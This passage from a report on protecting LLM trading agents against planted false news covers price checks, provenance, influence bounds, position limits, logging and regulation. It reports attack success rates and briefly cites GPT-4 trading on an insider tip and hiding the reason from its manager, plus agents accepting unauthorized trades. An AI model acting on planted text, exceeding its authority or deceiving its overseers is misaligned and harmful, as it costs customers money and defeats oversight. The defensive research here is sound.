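Wang and Saxena propose that researchers compare defences by their attack success rate at a fixed false-positive rate, the share of genuine items or decisions that a defence wrongly blocks. A defence then couldn't score well just by blocking nearly everything. The genuine items in the test must include alarming news that is true. Wang and Saxena report a false-positive rate of about zero for their team with an aggregator, but the feed they used contained no such news. Their published test kit includes an example defence that combines a text filter with a trust score based on market indicators, company names and agreement between sources. They have not reported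 how well it works.

### Checking text against price history

A price record gives an agent evidence that someone who can only write text does not control. Liu and colleagues tested this idea on their Bitcoin trading agent. Before each decision, a program summarised the latest 30 days of prices using six indicators:

- the closing price
- the daily return
- volatility over five days
- the largest fall over 20 days
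- the gap between short-term and long-term trends
- a score for unusual movements

The program also found earlier periods that resembled the current one and reported what happened next. The agent read this summary along with the news so it could give less weight to text that did not fit the market.

| | Without price check | With price check |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | 26.67% | 18.33% |
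| Share of retrieved text that was planted | 69% | 41.66% |
| Return under attack | 22.27% | 32.26% |

This is the most direct test of a check that uses evidence outside the text, but it covers only 60 days. The fall from 26.67% to 18.33% means 11 decisions changed instead of 16, a difference that chance could easily produce. The higher return is also weak evidence, because several attacks in the same experiment raised the agent's return above the 23.5% it earned without false news.

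The drop in planted text is harder to explain, because a summary of prices doesn't obviously affect which articles an agent retrieves. The agent's memory may contribute, since it stores both market data and earlier decisions.

Price history is most useful for catching false claims about prices. It is little help in checking reports of a sudden arrest or a recall, which would be a surprise whether the report was true or false. An agent that distrusts any news that contradicts the recent trend could also ignore genuine surprises, which are often the most valuable news. The experiment did not measure this effect.

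### Checking who issued an item

An agent could also require provenance, meaning verifiable evidence of who issued an item and how it reached the agent. For company news, it could act only on claims it can trace to the company through a digital signature or a filing number from EDGAR, the SEC's public database. This rule would have exposed the Emulex release, which the company had not issued. It would also block the false press releases that succeeded in 31.5% of Feng and colleagues' attacks.

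Wang and Saxena propose such a rule but do not test it. They note that the infrastructure it needs does not exist yet, and that "a signature binds origin, not truth". A company can sign a misleading release. A newswire's signature proves only that the wire distributed an item, and Internet Wire did distribute the Emulex hoax.

The delay from checking depends on the type of news. For earnings, checking the filing would often require no waiting, because 72% of the earnings items that Feng and colleagues matched to a filing appeared after the filing. Other events can take much longer to confirm. US companies generally have four business days to report a major event such as the departure of a chief executive, and many newsworthy events require no filing. An agent that requires a signature will also miss true rumours, because they don't have one.

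Weaker forms of provenance are already practical. Rizvani and colleagues recommend that vendors record the source and retrieval time of every headline and disclose how they clean the text. These records can help investigators find the channel that delivered a false story, but they can't prove that a story is true.

The source label should also stay with the information after the agent processes it. Feng and colleagues' system labels every stored record as trusted, semi-trusted or untrusted, and no later step can raise a record's status. Without such labels, an anonymous post could enter the agent's memory as an ordinary belief and appear in later prompts without its source.

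### Do independent sources agree?

A second source helps only if it has evidence of its own. Suppose two outlets each repeat a given false story 5% of the time. If they check the story independently, both will repeat it only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If the second outlet always copies the first, both will repeat it 5% of the time. If it copies half the time, the rate is about 2.6%.

The number of outlets reporting a claim can be misleading. In the 2025 tariff-pause case, for example, Reuters relied on CNBC, which was itself still looking for a source. An attacker can also invent agreement between sources in a single post. Posts that claimed several sources had reached the same conclusion changed 62% of the decisions made by Wang and Saxena's agent.

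In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena suggest counting sources by their "upstream independence". If three outlets cite Larkfield's release and a fourth has spoken to the safety regulator, the story has two sources. In the tariff case, the count would have been zero, because no outlet could name anyone who had confirmed the claim. None of the 15 academic trading systems they reviewed combines checks on provenance with checks across sources. They recommend testing such a rule against an attacker who can easily create sources. Fifty new websites could each claim to have an insider, so the rule also needs a way to decide which sources can count.

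The two kinds of check would have caught different historical cases:

| False report | Look for a statement from the company or government concerned | Count the outlets that carry the story |
|---|---|---|
| Emulex, 2000 | Catches it: Emulex had not issued the release | Misses it once a news service repeats the release |
| White House explosions, 2013 | Catches it: the White House had announced nothing | Catches it only if reposts don't count |
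| Tariff pause, 2025 | Catches it: the White House had announced nothing | Misses it by 10:19 |
| Paid articles about Galena, 2013–14 | Misses it: the company was behind the campaign | Misses it: there were at least a dozen articles |

Checking for an official statement works better in these cases, but they are all false reports. The same rule would have rejected every true story that appeared before an official statement. An agent that waits for confirmation will also gain almost nothing from true rumours, because in *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, prices barely moved when the later reports came out.

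Feng and colleagues built a system that requires corroboration before it sells an entire holding because of bad news. Articles under two different bylines must report the problem, and trusted data must support it. The supporting evidence can be a serious SEC filing from the past seven days, such as a bankruptcy notice, or an unusually large fall in the share price relative to the market. In their tests, no attack removed a stock that the trusted data ranked among the best unless this evidence was present. A single planted report could still make the system halve a holding.

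The price condition has a weakness that these tests could not show, because the attacker in them controlled text but not prices. A hoax that other traders believe can cause the price fall that the system accepts as evidence. If an agent had seen two articles about the Emulex release while the shares were falling by 59%, the same false report could have satisfied both conditions.

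## How can the damage from a false item be limited?

Some false items will pass every check, and the model will treat them as true. A developer can still limit how far each one moves a position. Feng and colleagues built their weekly trading system around such a limit, which they call an influence bound. Ordinary code enforces it, whatever the language model outputs in response to the news.

### How the influence bound works

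The system chooses 20 of 100 large US stocks. It first gives each stock a trusted score, which estimates how likely the stock is to beat the median stock over the coming week. This score is based on 24 measures of prices, company accounts and the economy. Someone who can only write news cannot change any of these measures. Another 12 measures, drawn from company and policy news, produce a text score. The system fits the trusted score first, so the text score can explain only what the other data leave unexplained.

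Code then adds the two scores but caps the second:

combined score = trusted score + text score, with the text score held between −κ and κ.

The cap κ is twice the standard deviation of the 100 trusted scores. Three rules restrict what the combined score can change:

- Only stocks whose trusted score ranks 30th or better can enter the portfolio.
- The ten stocks with the highest trusted scores get their places first, and text alone cannot remove them.
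- Text can reduce a stock's weight but cannot raise it above the level that the trusted data set.

Suppose the trusted scores follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10, so the cap is 0.20. An attacker plants false reports about three stocks, each alarming or exciting enough to reach the cap:

| Trusted rank | Trusted score | Planted report | Text score after the cap | Combined score | Result |
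|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8th | 0.14 | Accounting fraud | −0.20 | −0.06 | Stays, perhaps at half its weight |
| 27th | 0.06 | Large contract | +0.20 | 0.26 | Enters the portfolio |
| 35th | 0.04 | Large contract | +0.20 | 0.24 | Cannot enter |

The stock ranked 27th overtakes nearly all the others. The one ranked 35th would do the same, but the code never considers it. The stock ranked 8th keeps its place, even though its combined score would now put it below 70th. The false report can at most halve that stock's weight, say from 5% of the portfolio to 2.5%, and the money stays in cash. The stock is removed only if there is a second byline and either a serious SEC filing or an unusual price fall supports the report.

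The entry rule limits the damage more than the cap does here. The stock ranked 30th is only about 0.03 behind the one ranked 20th, so even a text score far below the cap can reverse their order. The ten protected stocks fill half the places, but text can still decide which stocks fill the other ten, which hold half the money in an equally weighted portfolio.

Feng and colleagues prove that these limits hold for any language model and any number of planted items, including items the system stored in earlier weeks. No text can change a trusted score, so the lists of eligible and protected stocks stay the same whatever an attacker plants. The proof assumes that the attacker controls text but not prices. Feng and colleagues also tested the code with a simulated worst-case model, which rated ineligible stocks as highly as possible and reported serious problems at every protected one. The limits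 held in all 8,912 checks.

### What attackers could still do

The bound also held in the attack tests. No stock ranked below 30th entered the portfolio, and no protected stock left it on text alone. Within those limits, however, attackers often succeeded:

| Planted text | Aim | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact written as a news report | Bring a stock into the portfolio | 22.5% | 16.0% to 29.3% |
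| False press release | Bring a stock into the portfolio | 31.5% | 24.5% to 38.6% |
| Two false reports of a serious problem | Halve or remove a holding | 57.2% | 48.8% to 65.6% |

The simulated attacker knew how the system worked and which weights it was using that week. The first two rates apply only to eligible stocks that had missed selection, and the rate for a stock ranked 35th would be zero. In the third test, attacks succeeded 64% of the time against protected stocks and 46% of the time against other holdings, though the intervals overlap. Every successful attack on a protected stock halved the holding.

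A successful attack on one stock does little damage if each stock is a small part of the portfolio. Suppose each makes up 5%. If a planted item leads the agent to replace one stock with another that does 10 percentage points worse, the portfolio's return falls by 0.5 percentage points. If a false report leads the agent to sell half of a holding that then gains 10%, the portfolio misses a gain of 0.25%. An attacker who targets ten stocks at once could do ten times as much harm.

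Judging and screening each news item separately did not make attacks succeed less often, although Feng and colleagues had predicted that it would. The screens miss false facts. Judging all of a stock's news together did better, but probably only because the code for that method had learned to discount good news.

Combining the separate judgments by majority vote instead of averaging them lowered attack success by 6.4 percentage points, probably because one extreme item among several genuine ones can shift an average more easily than a majority.

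### What the bound costs when the news is true

The bound restricts true news as much as false news. If the company ranked 35th really has won a large contract, the system cannot buy its shares that week. If the company ranked 8th has committed fraud, the system keeps at least half the holding until a filing or a price fall supports the report. By then, much of the loss may have happened.

Feng and colleagues did not directly measure how much return is lost under the bound. The loss was probably small in their test, because they estimate that text added only 0.6 basis points a week to the portfolio's return relative to its benchmark, with an interval from −10.1 to 11.2. A model that gained more from the news would lose more under the same bound.

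The bound also protects the trusted ranking but does not improve it. The full system earned 7.3% a year above the risk-free rate, while holding all 100 stocks in equal amounts earned 17.4%. A version that used only numerical data and no model judgments earned 9.9%, so the news was not the main reason for the poor result.

Many LLM trading agents read prices and news in one prompt, so they have no separate trusted score. A developer could run such an agent twice, with and without the news, and use code to limit the difference between the two positions. If the agent would hold 100 Larkfield shares without the news and none with it, a limit of 25 shares would leave it with 75. This idea is untested, and some of the difference between the runs would be due to chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently.

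### Smaller positions for less trusted items

A simpler measure is to let the size of a position depend on how far the developer trusts the source. The case for it comes from the simple agent that Wang and Saxena attacked. Repeated false good news led it to buy about $16,000 of shares, although it had only $10,000 of its own money. The limits below are invented, but they show how much difference a limit could make:

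| Best source for the claim | Largest position | Loss if the price falls 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Any source, no limit | $16,000 | $1,600 |
| Company filing, 20% of own money | $2,000 | $200 |
| Newswire report, 10% | $1,000 | $100 |
| Anonymous post, 2% | $200 | $20 |

The limit on position size has to cover all untrusted items together. Otherwise an attacker could post ten times and get the agent to open ten positions. The limit also reduces the profit on true items in the same proportion as the loss on false ones.

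A limit makes losses smaller, but it can't make a bad source worth following. Suppose that a trade on a true item earns 3 basis points on average and a trade on a false one loses 100. If a share q of the source's items is false, the average result is

3(1 − q) − 100q,

which is negative once q exceeds 3/103, or about 2.9%. For a source less reliable than that, the right limit is zero.

Code outside the model has to enforce any limit on the agent's trades, because an agent may ignore a rule in its prompt. Ren and colleagues describe a test of 36 unauthorized actions. An agent without controls accepted all of them, and an agent with the rules in its prompt accepted 20. In a third design, the agent could only propose trades, and separate code checked its permissions before issuing a one-time token for each. This design accepted none of the 36 and still allowed all eight legitimate trades. The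 test is small, and it doesn't cover false news. A permission check would usually let through an order based on a false headline, because the agent is allowed to place it.

The code should also read the agent's holdings from the broker's records rather than from the agent's stored state. In one *TradeTrap* experiment that Ren and colleagues cite, tampering with that state led to a 61% loss, and the agent's risk control failed.

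Brokers already offer cruder limits. *Risks of Robinhood Using AI Agents to Trade, Make Purchases* (Alger, 2026) reports that Robinhood restricts agents' account access and spending. Such controls cap the customer's total loss, but they apply equally to trades based on a company filing and trades based on an anonymous post, so an agent could still commit all the money it controls because of one false post. No published study appears to have tested position limits that vary by source on trading agents.

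### Delays, human approval and trading halts

Researchers also don't appear to have tested these three measures on agents that read false news. Past hoaxes give some idea of how each measure could limit the damage.

Waiting before trading on a report gives the people concerned time to deny it if it is false. The White House denied the tariff pause 22 minutes after the first known post, and Bloomberg carried United's denial 23 minutes after receiving the old bankruptcy story. After the false Associated Press post in 2013, the Dow recovered within about ten minutes. A half-hour wait would have been enough in all three cases, but too short for the Emulex release, because Nasdaq halted trading 59 minutes after it came out. For paid articles promoting small companies, even a month would usually have been too short.

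An agent that trades once a week loses little by waiting an hour before it trades, but one that trades on the first price reaction would lose most of its possible profit. The delay helps only if the agent looks for a denial before trading. None of the nine kinds of attack in Feng and colleagues' tests included a later denial, so their results do not show how much a weekly system benefits from being slow.

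Human approval can also fail, because the customer may have read the same false headline. Even professionals at newsrooms and trading desks believed the tariff report. An approval screen would be more useful if it showed the news item that prompted the order, who published it and whether anyone had confirmed it.

Requiring the owner to approve every order is also less practical for strategies that trade often, and a signal as weak as news becomes valuable only over thousands of small trades. If each check took two minutes, an agent that makes 40 trades a day would need 80 minutes of its owner's time. Owners would probably start approving orders without reading them. Asking for approval only when an order is unusually large or rests on an unconfirmed report would keep the number of checks manageable.

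Exchanges can halt trading, but usually after much of the damage is done. Emulex had fallen 59% before Nasdaq stopped trading. The halt kept other holders from selling at the low price but came too late for those who had already sold. Market-wide halts require a much larger shock than most hoaxes cause. In the US, the S&P 500 must fall 7% to trigger the first one, and the false post in 2013 moved the market by about 1%. During a halt, an agent should discard its pending orders and read the news again before trading resumes.

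### Tracing a trade back to an item

When a false item causes a trade, someone has to find the item and everything else it affected. Feng and colleagues' system makes this easier by writing a decision card for every stock it holds, buys or sells. The combined score is a sum, so the card can divide it exactly among the data and news items behind it. For the stock ranked 27th, the card might list 0.06 from trusted data, 0.17 from the false contract report and 0.03 from other news, for a total of 0.26.

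The planted item was at the top of the card in 88% of successful attacks (interval 81% to 94%). A reviewer would still have to determine whether the item was false. A system that makes one judgment about all of a stock's news cannot produce such a card, because it doesn't score each item separately.

For other agents, a reviewer has to reconstruct the decision from logs. The test that Ren and colleagues propose is whether a reviewer can do so from the records alone. For the sale of Larkfield shares, the log would need to contain something like this:

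| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Every item the agent read, with its source and times | Larkfield's release, published 10:00, first seen 10:04 |
| Stored beliefs that the agent used | "Larkfield has had quality problems since March", with a link to the item behind it |
| Exact model version, prompt and settings | The version in use at 10:05 |
| The agent's stated reason and confidence | "Recall will raise costs", 80% |
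| The order, its purpose and the limits it passed | Sell 50 of 100 shares to reduce risk |
| Any human approval or change | Owner approved at 10:05 |
| The broker's confirmation | 50 shares sold at $38.80 |

The agent's stated reason for a trade is the weakest evidence among these records. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader under pressure, usually traded on an insider tip and then hid the real reason from its manager. The broker's confirmation is much stronger evidence because the agent cannot change it.

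An agent's stored beliefs matter when it acts days after reading an item. In Ren and colleagues' invented Nvidia example, a loss on Day 9 prompts a review. With a full log, the reviewer can trace both earlier purchases to the altered headline, discover that the source feed never carried it, and leave an unrelated bond trade from Day 4 alone. The reviewer would also find that the agent believes it has bought 3,000 shares when the broker's records show 2,800.

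The typical successful attack in Na and colleagues' experiment caused no financial loss, so a firm looking for such attacks would need to review samples of profitable trades as well as losing ones.

A reviewer can rerun a decision with and without the suspect item, but one pair of runs proves little. Ren and colleagues cite a study that reran agents on financial tasks more than 4,700 times and found that leading models repeated their answers on identical inputs 50% to 96% of the time. Models with 7 to 20 billion parameters were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate. With a leading model, the reviewer would therefore have to run each version many times and compare how often the agent trades.

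Teams of agents are even harder to investigate. On a general benchmark of failed team tasks, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

Published studies rarely record what such a review would need. In their November 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues looked for five elements: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link between each order and its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. The most any study recorded was three. Ren and colleagues call their classification provisional, partly because they could read only summaries of some studies. The survey covers research systems, so brokers may keep fuller records than it suggests.

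### Who is responsible?

Planting a false item to profit from the price move is already illegal in many countries. US law bans deceptive statements in connection with buying or selling shares, and Mark Jakob went to prison for the Emulex hoax. Wang and Saxena note that regulators treat manipulation through social media as covered by existing rules. An agent that learns by itself to post misleading messages, as Byrd's simulated trader did, would be a harder case, because US securities-fraud law generally requires proof of intent or recklessness.

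Investment firms that trade with algorithms have separate duties under the EU's RTS 6 rules. They must test their algorithms, check orders before sending them, monitor trading in real time, keep records and be able to shut an algorithm down. In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued a non-binding briefing to help national supervisors apply the binding rules on algorithmic trading consistently, including to AI. Ren and colleagues report that under the briefing a firm stays fully responsible for algorithms it gets from others.

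The law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* explains that firms must retest an algorithm after any change that may alter its behaviour, and must time-stamp, approve and record the change. An update to a hosted language model seems to qualify, but providers sometimes update models without notice. Stress tests must also show that a system can handle twice the volume of messages or trades of the previous six months, but a system that passes could still sell everything after one false headline.

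The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), US bank regulators' main guidance on models, excludes generative and agentic AI, including LLM agents, as "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with two other agencies on 17 April. Banks must still choose suitable controls for these systems under their own governance. The exclusion has limited effect on retail customers because the guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. The agencies plan to request information about generative and agentic AI, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026).

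Retail brokers answer to the SEC and to FINRA, the industry's own regulator. FINRA states in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. It warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the user's authority, and suggests that firms consider limits on what agents can do, human checks, and logs of prompts, outputs and model versions. In the post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert includes trade-execution agents among the types that brokers are exploring, but states that the post creates no new requirements. Both texts focus on agents that brokers use themselves, whereas many retail customers connect an agent from another company.

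FINRA has published a newer report. Almazora (2026) writes in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that FINRA wants brokers to tighten their controls on AI in 2027.

The SEC has not publicly settled how its rules apply to customers' own agents. In their June 2026 letter, Foster, Sherman and five other members of Congress asked the SEC whether it had required or recommended position limits, trade approval or transaction logs. They also asked whether a broker's duties change when a customer connects an outside agent, and whether the SEC had assessed the risk of agents acting on manipulated information or social-media rumours. They requested answers by 31 July, but the SEC does not appear to have published any. A customer whose agent trades on a false post therefore cannot be sure whether the broker or the AI developer owes any compensation.
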